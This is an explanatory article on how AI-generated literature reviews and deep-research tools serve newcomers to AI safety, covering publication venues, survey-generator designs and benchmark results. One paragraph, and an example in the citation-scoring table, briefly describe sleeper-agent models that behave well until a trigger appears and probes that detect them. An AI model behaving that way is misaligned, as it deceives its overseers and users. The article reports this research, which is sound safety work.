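# AI-generated literature reviews and deep-research tools for newcomers to AI safety

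## What do newcomers to AI safety want from a review, and where is the literature?

In an AI-generated literature review, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) summarizes the research on a topic, usually after searching for papers and reading at least part of them. Someone moving into AI safety can get one within minutes, before opening a paper. This is appealing in a young field that publishes much of its work outside journals, but a newcomer can't tell what the review leaves out. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of these tools on AI safety literature. Most measurements come from other fields, and many concern models weaker than those of December 2026.

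People disagree about what counts as AI safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, compiled yearly by the consultancy Arb Research, used the term in its 2025 edition for technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Others also include deliberate misuse and government policy. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and researchers often use the word for nearly the same field as AI safety.

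A subfield is a group of researchers who work on a common problem and mostly share methods and vocabulary. Interpretability is one of the larger ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as the effort to go beyond watching models' outputs and understand what they learn and why they behave as they do. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch they survey, researchers study a model's internal workings and test what causes its behaviour. For example, they might switch off one component of a network and see whether a behaviour disappears.

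Scalable oversight is another subfield, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) asked how to make limited human oversight sufficient for training a model. Bowman and colleagues (2022) asked how to supervise systems that may outperform people at the task. A firm checking a million trivial outputs a day has only the first problem, while a lone expert checking a single superhuman proof has only the second. *Comprehension Audits* says its authors know of no literature on applying limited human oversight to large volumes of AI output. A review that used only Bowman's definition could be accurate throughout and still not lead its reader to that gap.

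### What a survey gives a newcomer

The *Literature Reviews* page on LessWrong, a community forum with a good deal of AI safety writing, describes a review as a gateway to the latest or most valuable research, useful to newcomers in fields where textbooks don't exist or are too broad or out of date. AI safety is one such field. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers' preference for fast, informal exchange had made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter.

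Most basically, newcomers want a short reading list that indicates what to read first and why. Arb Research's 2025 review has about 800 links, up from roughly 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, partly because the compilers looked harder. The interpretability survey by Barez and colleagues is more than 180 pages long, including about fifty pages of references. Both are too long to read in full before starting.

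Newcomers also want help with vocabulary. Besides defining terms, a survey can show where researchers use them differently and how they relate to work in other fields. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers use "concept", "feature" and "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently, so papers under the same label support different conclusions. For instance, showing that an intervention changes a model's behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Newcomers may also fail to recognise ideas they already know when the terms are unfamiliar. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into millions of separate features, build directly on decades of work in sparse coding. A neuroscientist or signal-processing engineer may already have half the background but not realise it until someone points out the connection.

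A survey also divides its subject into topics, and how it does so is partly a matter of judgment. Kirchner and colleagues reported in 2022 that alignment research had no universally accepted set of subfields. They sorted the papers into five clusters by computer, but acknowledged that the number of clusters was a partly subjective choice. Arb Research sorts work into about 70 "agendas", which may be defined by shared methods, shared aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Newcomers who see one of these schemes first will probably assume that the field is actually divided that way.

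Newcomers also need to know about the field's standing disagreements, which matter a lot when choosing a thesis topic or a job. In interpretability, a pragmatic camp wants tools for monitoring and steering models now, without waiting for a complete explanation of how they work. An ambitious camp wants a complete causal explanation, even if it takes a great deal of resources. Barez and colleagues set out six such orientations and say that many of them rest on a largely untested assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. A newcomer could read thirty good papers in the subfield without coming across that point. Arb Research also tries to list critiques of each agenda, though its compilers say that technical critiques are somewhat rare and that their coverage of them is probably poor.

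Together, these wants amount to orientation. In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, an essay from August 2025, the librarian Aaron Tay came to think that the tools are useful for orientation rather than for producing prose to paste into a paper. Tay values them for a map of the field with a timeline, the founding papers, the main research groups, a suggested reading order and the open questions. Tay's second reason for not using the prose is that researchers tend to angle a review for their own paper towards their research question. A fair comparison with AI-generated reviews therefore has to allow for the slant in human reviews too.

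### Where the research appears

AI safety research appears on arXiv and at academic conferences, on forums, and on the websites of AI laboratories. In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues collected 707 alignment papers from arXiv, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 1,326 items from blogs and personal sites. Those numbers are old, and a forum post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper. More usefully, they found that theoretical research, including work on the foundations of alignment and on governance, tended to appear on the forum, and applied research on arXiv. A search of only one of the two would have given a lopsided picture of the field, and the reader could not have told this from the results.

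arXiv is a free server where researchers post papers before peer review. Moderators screen submissions, but they don't referee them, so a paper can be public within days. The large machine-learning conferences do send papers to referees, which takes months, and many papers appear on arXiv first and at a conference later. In both cases the paper ends with a formal list of references. That list is what lets a scholarly index, a database of papers and the citation links between them, connect one work to the next.

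Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has taken review articles only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review, as *Attention Authors* (2025) explains. Ordinary research papers are unaffected. The Decoder reported that volunteer moderators were facing a surge of review articles that language models had probably written, many with little original insight. The rule should raise the average quality of the surveys a newcomer finds on arXiv but also delay them, which matters in a subfield that changes in months.

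On forums, authors post their work when they decide it is ready, and readers review it afterwards in public, through votes and comments. That review can be thorough or absent, depending on who reads the post. The Alignment Forum opened under that name in October 2018. Its founders, quoted in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, wanted a hub where established researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join in. Kirchner and colleagues found that forum posts usually had one author or a small team, while some arXiv papers had more than sixty. Forum authors also tend to cite by hyperlink. When Arb Research looked for critiques, it used both LessWrong's record of links between posts and Google Scholar's "cited by" lists, because neither properly covers what the other does. Many of the field's own literature reviews are also forum posts. LessWrong lists the shallow reviews of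 2023, 2024 and 2025, and an earlier yearly series that ran from 2018 to 2021.

AI labs use their websites both to announce full papers and to publish informal work. Many posts on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announce papers, but the team set it up for research notes and early findings that it doesn't think warrant full publication. *Hello World*, the opening post of OpenAI's alignment blog, similarly promises sketches and notes alongside more technical pieces, published early to get feedback. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, an OpenAI researcher explained that the company started the blog because its safety work was often too short or informal for the main blog, and most of its researchers were not on LessWrong. One commenter replied that their own team mostly posts informal work straight to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Another asked OpenAI to copy its posts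 there so that people would see them, which suggests that even people in the field miss work on sites they don't read.

Informal publications also contain useful results. In April 2024 Anthropic posted a note called "Simple Probes can Catch Sleeper Agents". A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to behave well until some trigger appears. The note showed that a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could tell, almost without error, when the trigger had taken effect. Barez and colleagues cite the result in their chapter on why testing behaviour alone is not enough. Their survey does more than most reviews to help newcomers tell peer-reviewed results from research notes, because it prints citations to formally published work in orange and citations to everything without peer review, from preprints to blog posts, in green. They add that work marked green can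 still be reliable, since some of it comes from leading organisations and may have had substantial internal review.

### The tools

The simplest tool is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with web search turned off. It writes only from what it learned in training, so it can't cover work published after that, and it has no list of documents to check references against. Chatbots now often search without being asked, and a user who doesn't look for links may not know whether the chatbot searched.

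Search tools built on a scholarly index, such as Elicit and Consensus, start from real records, and most now also summarize what they find. According to Dupple's *The Best AI Research Tools in 2026 (Compared and Ranked)* (2026), both were still available in September 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *Beyond search*, these two and a third tool, Undermind, all draw on Semantic Scholar, a database of more than 200 million scholarly publications. Elicit and Consensus also use the indexes PubMed and OpenAlex. Someone who subscribes to all three tools may therefore be searching largely the same collection, ranked in three ways, and switching tools may not turn up a document that Semantic Scholar lacks.

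A deep-research assistant on the open web is a language-model agent that searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a cited report. Dupple listed ChatGPT Deep Research and Perplexity as current examples. In principle, such an assistant can reach a forum post or a laboratory page as easily as a journal article, but it also has to assess which pages are reliable, while a scholarly index has already done some of that filtering. In August 2025, Tay preferred the index-based tools for academic work, mainly because the general ones invented references far more often, but the models behind both kinds of tool have changed since.

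Vendors sell both sorts of product as "deep research", which makes them hard to tell apart. Librarians have started adding an adjective, and LMU's *AI-Generated Tools for Academic Research*, a university library guide, reserves "academic deep research" for tools such as Undermind, Elicit and Consensus that search scholarly data. The distinction matters to a newcomer to AI safety because it determines whether a tool searches the forums.

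Automated survey generators go furthest, retrieving papers on a topic, planning an outline and writing a full survey article with a bibliography. AutoSurvey, published in 2024, is a well-known example. Most of these programs have been released as research code. Few newcomers will run one, but they may well read its output if somebody else has posted it under an ordinary title with human authors.

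### What a good review has to get right

The obvious test of a review is completeness, usually measured by search recall, the share of relevant works that a search finds. Someone must first decide which works are relevant. In a subfield with disputed borders, that is a judgement, so two experts may give the same tool different scores. Even Arb Research's careful review, made largely by hand, is incomplete, and Arb warns that the absence of a paper or researcher from its list is not strong evidence against their relevance.

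Citations must also be accurate, and they can fail in two ways. A fabricated citation refers to a work that doesn't exist, which a reader can discover in a minute. An unsupported citation refers to a real work that doesn't contain the claim attributed to it, which a reader can discover only by reading the work. Tay gives the example "The Earth is flat (Tay 2022)", which is a sound citation if Tay 2022 contains that claim, even though the claim is false. A review can therefore report its sources faithfully and still repeat their mistakes.

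A third test is which of the relevant works a tool picks, since no review includes everything. A tool might choose sensibly for a beginner, or it might show popularity bias, choosing highly cited work more often than its relevance warrants. It might also leave out forum and laboratory material entirely. Checking each citation for errors may not reveal either problem.

The last test is how the review frames a subfield, meaning the vocabulary, categories and questions it uses to present it. Tay responds to the objection that it is dangerous to use these tools in an area one doesn't understand by arguing that occasional errors do little harm to a reader who only wants the gist and intends to read the papers anyway. That seems right about a stray unsupported citation, but it is much less reassuring about framing, because framing is part of the gist and the papers the reader goes on to read will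 tend to be the ones the review recommended.

Framing lock-in occurs when a newcomer, or a whole field, keeps the first framing they meet because their later searches and reading depend on it. In 2025, Arb Research came across competing terms that could lead to this. Its compilers searched arXiv for "AI alignment" and "AI safety", and also for "steerability", which they call a competing term used by some academics. *STEER-BENCH* (2025), a test of 13 language models, defines steerability as a model's ability to adapt its outputs to the guidance, preferences, norms or constraints that users or developers provide. Many safety researchers would consider that part of alignment.

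Suppose a newcomer asks for a review of alignment, and the tool matches words in titles. It misses *STEER-BENCH* and other papers whose titles use "steerability" instead. The newcomer picks up the word "alignment" from the review and uses it in the next query, and the second batch of papers confirms that this is what people call the subject. Someone who began with "steerability" would miss papers with "alignment" in the title in the same way. Both reviews could have these gaps even if every citation were correct.

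How often this happens with real tools would have to be tested. A tool that searches by meaning or reads full text could still find *STEER-BENCH*, because its introduction also talks about aligning models with diverse cultural norms. Adding the second word to every query can bring in papers that use it in a different sense. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses it to describe whether a researcher can push a model's output towards a chosen concept by altering its internal activity. Searching for "alignment" has a similar problem. Arb Research's search for it returned papers on sequence indexing, which the compilers had to filter out.

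Larger divisions in the field could affect a newcomer in the same way. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe alignment research as running on two largely parallel tracks. The safety track deals with deceptive or scheming systems and existential risk, while the ethics track deals with present harms and the reproduction of social bias. They don't attribute the split to search tools, but a newcomer who asks an assistant about "AI safety" and one who asks about "AI ethics" may get reading lists that barely overlap, and each list may look like the whole subject.

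## How does a program produce a literature review?

A program that writes a literature review selects papers in several rounds before it starts writing, and the finished review rarely shows these rounds. A paper may be missing because it wasn't in the program's database, because its abstract uses unusual wording, or because it didn't fit any section of the outline. A reader can't tell these cases apart without knowing roughly how the program works.

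### AutoSurvey, the starting point

*AutoSurvey* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) described the steps that most later survey generators build on. The user supplies a topic, and the program compares it with a database of 530,000 computer science papers from arXiv. The database holds an embedding of each paper, a list of numbers computed from the title and abstract so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. AutoSurvey retrieves the 1,200 papers closest to the topic. This method can find relevant papers that use different words from the topic, but no later step can retrieve a work that isn't in the database, such as a forum post that isn't also on arXiv.

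In 2024, 1,200 abstracts were too much text for most language models to handle at once. AutoSurvey therefore divides them at random into batches of 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), drafts an outline from each batch, and merges the drafts into one outline with eight sections. Each subsection gets a title and a short description. The merged outline may leave out small topics. At around 250 tokens per abstract, there would be about ten batches. If ten of the 1,200 papers deal with an unusual question, each batch will contain about one of them, which is probably too few for the question to get its own heading.

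The program assigns papers to sections by searching the whole database again, using each subsection's description as the query and taking the 60 closest papers. This search can retrieve a paper that the first one missed if the paper resembles one of the descriptions. Otherwise, no later step searches for it. A line of work is therefore more likely to be left out of the review because the outline omits it than because the first search missed it.

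The program then writes all the subsections in parallel. The model gets up to the first 1,500 tokens of each paper, roughly the abstract and introduction, so it never reads a limitations section near the end. In *SurveyWeave*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the released code for comparison with their own system and found that the code used even less, drafting from abstracts alone.

To cite a paper, the model writes out its title, and the program links that title to the closest match in the database. This guarantees that every reference exists. But if the model writes a title from memory or makes one up, the program will still link it to the nearest real paper. A made-up title then becomes a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim, which is harder for a reader to catch than a fabricated reference. The program can also mistake other text for a title. Zhang and colleagues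 had to undo links it had made from bracketed mathematics.

Finally, the model revises each subsection alongside its neighbours and checks the citations against the same retrieved papers. This check can remove a bad citation but can't reveal a paper that the search missed. The program produces two complete surveys this way, and language-model judges pick the better one. According to Wang and colleagues, each survey costs $1.20 and takes three minutes.

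### What later systems changed

In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Hierarchical Citation Graph for Automated Survey Generation*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2025) objected that such programs treat papers as isolated records. Their system, SurveyG, builds a citation graph, a network that links papers to the papers they cite. It collects about 1,500 candidate papers and ranks them by citations divided by one plus the number of years since publication. The top papers, usually eight to ten, become the "foundation" layer. The program sorts the rest by date into "development" and "frontier" layers. It then summarizes groups of closely linked papers within each layer and follows the links from each foundation paper to later work. The writing model drafts its outline from these summaries.

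Following the links gives the survey a rough storyline. When Nguyen and colleagues removed that step, a language-model judge's score for synthesis fell from 92.2 to 84.8 out of 100. But each storyline starts from a heavily cited paper. A two-year-old paper with 90 citations gets a ranking score of 30, while one published this year with 10 citations gets 10, so the newer paper will probably appear only as a successor to another paper. A paper with no chain of links to a foundation paper can still appear in a group summary, but not in a storyline. SurveyG can recover some omissions because a second agent criticizes the draft and proposes further searches of the database.

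*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on what the program reads and how it cites. The program searches Semantic Scholar and then follows citation links in both directions from the papers it finds, a technique called snowballing. Where it can get the full text, it makes notes on each paper's contributions, methods, experiments, assumptions and limitations. Otherwise it uses the abstract. It groups the papers by theme, compares them within each group, and examines any code the papers link to.

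DeepSurvey then assigns papers to sections before writing, and the model drafting a section gets only the notes on that section's papers, an approach called "evidence-constrained writing". After each paragraph, the program checks the citations against the assigned papers and rewrites the paragraph if it finds an error. Without this whole stage, only 61% of citations led to a valid record, compared with 99.6% in the full system. Removing the full-text notes reduced the share of statements supported by their sources only from 0.630 to 0.600, whereas replacing the live search with a fixed database reduced it to 0.447.

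The constraint also means that if the program assigns a paper to the wrong section, the model writing the section where it belongs can't use it. The surveys are fairly selective, citing an average of 68 papers overall and 105 in computer science.

SurveyWeave, from November 2026, can revise earlier steps of a review, as human authors do. Its three agents handle the papers, the outline and the survey text respectively, and review one another's work. If the writing agent finds that two sections overlap or that one lacks evidence, it can request a new outline or more papers. Zhang and colleagues believe theirs is the first design in which problems found during writing can change the paper collection, the outline and the assignment of papers to sections. An early omission can therefore be corrected later if one of the agents detects it.

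The published figures show how many papers drop out along the way. The corpus holds 294,000 papers, mostly from four arXiv categories. On 36 test topics, a language model judged about 5,400 papers per topic, and the program kept about 1,600. For each section of the survey, the paper agent normally looked at the top 30 candidates and picked between three and ten. The finished surveys cited 157 papers on average, so about nine in ten of the papers kept for a topic were not cited in its survey.

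Some of these cuts follow fixed rules. The model judges papers in batches of 100, starting with those that a cheaper program ranks as most relevant, and stops once two batches in a row contain fewer than 4% relevant papers. It could therefore stop before reaching a cluster of relevant papers with unfamiliar vocabulary. The program then tests a random sample of up to 100 unjudged papers, but this is a weak safeguard. If 300 relevant papers remained among the 289,000 or so unjudged ones, the sample would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. Within each section, the program ranks older papers by citation count and recent ones by a quality score from a language model. The tool that builds the PDF rejects citations to anything outside the paper collection. The outline agent searches the web for ways to divide the field, so a forum post could influence the outline even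 though the survey couldn't cite it.

### The deep-research loop

A newcomer might ask a deep-research assistant for an introduction to scalable oversight. Assistants that search the open web usually have no fixed collection of papers. Zhang and colleagues note that these tools are built for reports based on dozens of web pages, while a survey may need hundreds or thousands of papers.

The assistant first breaks the request into sub-questions, drawing largely on what its model learned in training. If a term in the request has two standard definitions and the model associates it with only one, the assistant may not plan a search for the other. Some systems try to broaden the plan. STORM, a research prototype that writes Wikipedia-style articles, does this by simulating conversations between a topic expert and writers with different perspectives.

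The assistant then turns each sub-question into a search query and gets back a list of titles and short extracts. It opens only some of the results, choosing them based on little more than the title, the extract and the site's name, so it may skip a research note with an obscure title and open a company's explainer instead. Some pages fail to load, and the assistant may read only the start of a long PDF. It may also shorten its notes to make room for more text, and in doing so can lose a finding from a page it opened.

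The assistant takes names and terms for its next queries from the pages it reads. This is the loop's main advantage over AutoSurvey's fixed sequence, since a work missed in the first round can turn up in the third. But something the assistant reads has to point towards that work, so the first pages it opens affect what it can find later. It stops searching when the model judges that it has enough or when it reaches a limit on time or cost. On the open web, it has no list of unread papers, so it can't draw even a small random sample of them. It then writes the report, which may cite only some of the pages it read. If the tool displays its searches and the pages it opened, a user can often work out at which step it missed or dropped a particular paper.

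There is a little evidence on how this approach compares with survey generators. Zhang and colleagues asked Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, to search the web and write surveys on the same topics. Codex came second on coverage, scoring 89.5 out of 100 to SurveyWeave's 92.5. But it had the lowest score of the systems they ran for attaching citations to the statements that needed them, with 64.4 compared to 84.0 for AutoSurvey running on the same model. Codex isn't a commercial deep-research product, so products of that kind may do better or worse.

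### Scoring the citations

Wang and colleagues scored citations with two measures from earlier work, and many later papers have adopted them. A program extracts statements from the survey along with the sources cited for each. A judge model then checks whether the sources together support the statement.

Citation recall = supported statements ÷ all statements checked

Citation precision = citations that count ÷ all citations attached to those statements

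A citation counts only if the statement passes and the citation does some of the work. Either it supports the statement alone, or the remaining citations would fail without it. Here is an invented example with five statements and eight citations:

| Statement | Citations | Do they support it together? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A method finds separate features inside a model | 1 | Yes | 1 |
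| 2. A probe detected a hidden trigger | 2 | Yes, but one paper is enough and the other is irrelevant | 1 |
| 3. A technique worked on small models and failed on large ones | 2 | Yes, with each paper showing half | 2 |
| 4. Debate between models improves human judgement | 2 | No, both papers only mention debate | 0 |
| 5. Probes detect deception in all models | 1 | No, the paper tested one kind of model | 0 |

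The sources support three of the five statements, so citation recall is 0.60. Four of the eight citations count, so citation precision is 0.50.

Statement 5 shows the most common fault Wang and colleagues found in 100 unsupported claims from AutoSurvey. Of these claims, 51 stretched a finding beyond what the source showed, 39 had a citation that didn't fit the claim, and 10 misrepresented a relevant source.

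Citation recall, which is easy to confuse with search recall, doesn't measure how much of the literature a survey covers. A survey of interpretability that accurately cited the same paper in every sentence would score 1.0. The test can also skip statements without citations. Yang and colleagues check only statements that carry a citation, and their surveys have about 0.29 citations per sentence, so most sentences are probably never checked.

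### Why 91.4 and 0.630 are not comparable

SurveyG's citation recall is 91.40%, and the newer DeepSurvey's is 63.0%. The two numbers come from quite different tests, so they are not evidence that DeepSurvey cites much less accurately.

Nguyen and colleagues tested surveys that GPT-4o-mini wrote on ten computer science topics. They sampled 100 pairs of claims and citations from each survey and used DeBERTa, a comparatively small classifier, to check whether each citation supported its claim. Yang and colleagues covered 25 topics across biology, medicine, psychology, computer science and materials science. Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 both wrote and judged their surveys, comparing each cited statement with all its sources together. The two studies may therefore also differ in what they count as support. Statement 3 above, which rests on two papers jointly, could pass when the judge considers both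 papers together and fail when it considers one pair at a time.

AutoSurvey's citation recall is 82.25% in the SurveyG paper but 44.0% in the DeepSurvey paper, which gives some idea of how much the score depends on the test.

The SurveyG comparison also seems to use numbers copied from earlier papers. Its figures for AutoSurvey, 82.25 for recall and 77.41 for precision, are identical to those in the original AutoSurvey paper, even though the topics and the writing model were different. *SurveyX* (2025), which describes another survey generator, gives the same figures for AutoSurvey, and its own results also reappear unchanged in the SurveyG paper. If so, SurveyG's nine-point lead over AutoSurvey comes from comparing two separate experiments.

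Yang and colleagues reran the older systems, which makes their comparison more useful. With MiMo-V2.5 as the judge, DeepSurvey led AutoSurvey by 0.19 on citation recall. With GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and an earlier MiMo model as judges, the lead was between 0.03 and 0.05. It isn't clear that all the judges scored the same surveys. DeepSurvey came first every time, but the improvement in its citations over AutoSurvey may be fairly small.

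### What a language-model judge rewards

Language models usually score the rest of the survey as well. Wang and colleagues had them rate coverage, structure and relevance from 1 to 5. To get a 5 for coverage, a survey had to deal with all key and peripheral topics in detail, and to get a 5 for structure, it had to be tightly organized with smooth transitions. The models had no human survey to compare with, which Zhang and colleagues point out makes coverage hard to assess. A model can easily recognize an outline that looks complete and prose that is fluent and relevant, but it can recognize that a line of work is missing only if it already has information about that work.

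Current systems score so high on this scale that it no longer distinguishes them. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test, both AutoSurvey and DeepSurvey got 5 out of 5 on everything. Scores also vary a lot depending on which model is the judge. In the SurveyG tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave AutoSurvey's surveys 45.8 out of 100 for critical analysis, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 84.2.

Yang and colleagues replaced the old scale with a ten-point one that gives 40% of the weight to depth. They designed it for AI agents that already have broad knowledge of a field, so surveys earn little credit for restating background. A newcomer needs that background and might be better served by a survey with a lower score. In 24 blinded comparisons, human experts also preferred DeepSurvey's surveys overall to human-written ones 83% of the time, though they preferred DeepSurvey's writing quality only half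 the time. These experts had experience in the relevant fields, so the results don't show how well the surveys would work for beginners.

Zhang and colleagues compared SurveyWeave with a very simple method that wrote each survey in one call to a language model, using only the titles and abstracts of 300 papers from SurveyWeave's own collection. The simple method scored 81.1 out of 100, against 87.5 for SurveyWeave. The main judge was the same model that wrote the surveys, but the gap was even smaller on a second benchmark with a different judge, at 4.51 against 4.58 out of 5. Either the choice of papers accounts for most of a survey's quality, or the scores don't reflect much of what SurveyWeave gains from reading full texts and revising, which takes an average of $28 and nearly two hours per survey.

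Another way to score a survey is to test what someone could learn from it. *SurveyBench* (2025) uses quizzes, and found that machine-written surveys were coherent but fell short on technical detail, reasoning and abstracting core ideas. Wang and colleagues had earlier given a Claude model 50 multiple-choice questions about the literature. It got 58.4% right unaided, 67.6% with an AutoSurvey survey, and 73.6% with papers retrieved for the questions. Tests like these come closer to measuring what a newcomer wants from a survey, although the reader in Wang's test was also a language model.

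Other benchmarks compare the output with human-written surveys. Zhang and colleagues warn that comparing against only one survey rewards resemblance to it, so their benchmark, WeaveEval, draws on several earlier surveys. Even then, a system's score may drop only slightly if it omits a line of work that all of those surveys overlooked.

Most of these tests cover only computer science, so for *SurveyLens*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 human surveys, 100 from each of ten disciplines, and used them to write a separate scoring guide for each discipline. They also measured how closely each generated survey matched a human one, with a penalty for repetition so that a system couldn't gain by padding. Of the 11 systems they tested, Gemini Deep Research had the highest average score, 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.45 for AutoSurvey. The specialised generators all ran on a small Qwen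 model, which was also the main judge, so some of that difference may be due to the underlying models.

Results in computer science didn't always carry over to other disciplines. InteractiveSurvey, one of the specialised generators, scored 3.39 in computer science and 1.62 in sociology, while Gemini Deep Research scored 3.71 and 3.53. This could matter for someone entering AI governance, where much of the writing is closer to social science than to machine learning. Guo and colleagues also found that every type of system produced weak reference lists, which a newcomer would use to decide what to read next.

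## How much of a literature do the tools find, and how well do they synthesise it?

Counting the papers that a review misses requires knowing the whole literature in advance. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a review that the meteorologist David Schultz and two co-authors had published in 2025 on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. They had searched four sources for that exact phrase and collected 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Four were specifically about the plume, 14 used it as an integral part of their argument, and 84 only mentioned it in passing.

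With a known corpus, researchers can count what each tool missed. They can also give a tool all the articles, which rules out a poor search as the cause of a poor synthesis. Because Schultz took part in the new test, at least one judge knew the literature well enough to notice a plausible-sounding mistake.

### Searching for the 102 articles

In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave five tools the same prompt, which named the four sources and asked for as many articles containing the phrase as possible. They then reran two, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, after signing in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions.

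| Tool | Model | Articles found at first | Articles found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web) | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | not tested |

Together, the five tools found 57 articles in the first round. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so its true figure could be higher than 16. For a newcomer, the 18 articles that discuss the plume in some depth matter more than the total. Each tool found between four and 12 of those, so even the best search missed a third.

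The jump after login came mostly from journals on Wiley's platform, but subscriptions weren't the only obstacle. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Before login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex, which wasn't blocked, found eight. Logging in also got the agents past some of these blocks, so the test can't show how much of the jump came from subscriptions alone.

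Some articles were hard to find for other reasons. Web of Science, a large subscription index, covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", compared with 183 from Google Scholar, which searches full text. Wiley offers the older articles in one journal only as scanned images, which a text search can't read. The tools did better on recent work, finding 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards and 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Once logged in, Codex found older and newer articles about equally often, but Claude Code still found only 39% of the articles from before 2000.

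These results come from one narrow topic and an unusual task. Searching for an exact phrase is a good way to get a countable corpus, but it fills the corpus with articles that a newcomer wouldn't need. It also doesn't test whether the tools can find relevant work that uses other words, which would probably be the harder part of a search in AI safety. Al Kalbani and colleagues used entry-level paid plans and ran each tool only once per task, so some of the differences between tools may be chance.

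### How much chance matters

Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) give some idea of how large that chance variation can be in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*. They asked seven deep-research agents to find the 19 sources behind a table in a 2006 review of how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Each agent could list up to 20 articles and made five attempts with the same prompt.

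Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding 54% of the 19 sources on average, but individual runs found as few as seven and as many as 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro found between one and seven. GPT-5.5 averaged 39% and varied little between runs. A newcomer who runs a search once could therefore find half as many sources as someone else who enters the same request in the same product.

The same researchers also tested the models without the search step. Given the articles and an expert's prompt, GPT-5.5 extracted 96% of the expected values and experimental conditions correctly. When the agents had to find the articles themselves, none got more than 40% right. Most of the gap seems to come from finding the sources, although the prompts also differed.

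Tools can do better on narrower questions. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system for automated meta-analysis that included five of the seven studies in a human meta-analysis, or six after correcting for differences between the two reviews' methods. It also included three studies that the human reviewers hadn't. One came out after their search ended, and another was a preprint on a site they hadn't searched. Some of a tool's apparent errors may therefore be relevant studies missing from the human list.

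### Short reference lists in machine learning

The test closest to AI safety is on machine learning. In *Lacuna*, Weiss, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four research agents 25 topics from peer-reviewed surveys and compared the agents' references with those in the surveys. The best agent, which they built themselves, found 2.8% of the surveys' references.

The agents' recall was low mainly because they cited so few papers. The expert surveys cited about 140 papers each and the agents about six to 16, so an agent that chose perfectly would still have a recall of 11% at most. Precision, the share of an agent's citations that also appear in the expert survey, is more informative here. For the best agent it was about a third, or four of roughly 12 citations per report. The other eight may well be relevant, since no survey cites everything. None of the four agents was a commercial product, and the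 comparison matched papers by title, which can miss some matches.

In *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark built from published meta-analyses, deep-research agents also tended to give shorter, more precise lists, while simple one-pass retrieval gave broader ones. A short list may suit someone who wants to know what to read first. But it isn't evidence that nobody has worked on a question, though a newcomer looking for a thesis topic might treat it that way.

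### Following the bibliographies

One way to find more papers is snowballing, which means following citations from paper to paper. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) tested whether this could recover the reference lists of 250 computer science papers from June 2025, later than the training data of any model used. For each paper, a language model reads the text with its citations removed and writes search queries, which a program runs on arXiv, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The program then collects the papers that the results cite, the papers that those cite, and so on for up to three steps, and ranks everything by relevance.

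Keyword search alone never got much above 15% recall, even with around 100,000 results. Adding snowballing, which follows citations from the papers already found, raised recall above 80%. Most of the missing papers were only a few citations away from those the search had found, which suggests that poor recall is often due to the query rather than the index.

However, recall reached 80% only by the first 10,000 results. The best ranking method put 22% of the cited papers in its first 100 results and 52% in its first 1,000. The papers in the test had about 37 usable references each, so someone reading the first 100 results would find about eight of them. A program can read 10,000 abstracts, which a newcomer is unlikely to do, but the result then depends on how well it chooses among them.

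The program also started with the full text of a finished paper on the subject, which newcomers don't have. When Sahu and colleagues gave two existing search agents only the abstract, the agents found 28% and 31% of the references in their first 1,000 results. These agents differed from the program in other ways too, so having only the abstract may not explain their results. But a newcomer's one-line question gives a tool even less to search with than an abstract does.

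### Are human reference lists a fair standard?

Nearly all of these scores treat a human reference list as the right answer, which Sahu and colleagues argue is a poor standard. They had a language model rate each cited paper's relevance to the paper citing it from 0 to 5. Only 51% of the human citations scored 3 or more, the range they describe as at least moderately relevant. The two best AI rerankers (programs that re-order search results by relevance) produced lists of the same length in which 86% and 88% of papers scored that high.

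Some of the recall scores are low because human reference lists include papers that have little to do with the topic. A paper on language-model safety might cite PyTorch because its authors used it and ResNet because they built on it. A tool that omits these papers loses recall, but its reader misses little. So a recall of 50% against a human list is probably less bad than it sounds, at least in computer science.

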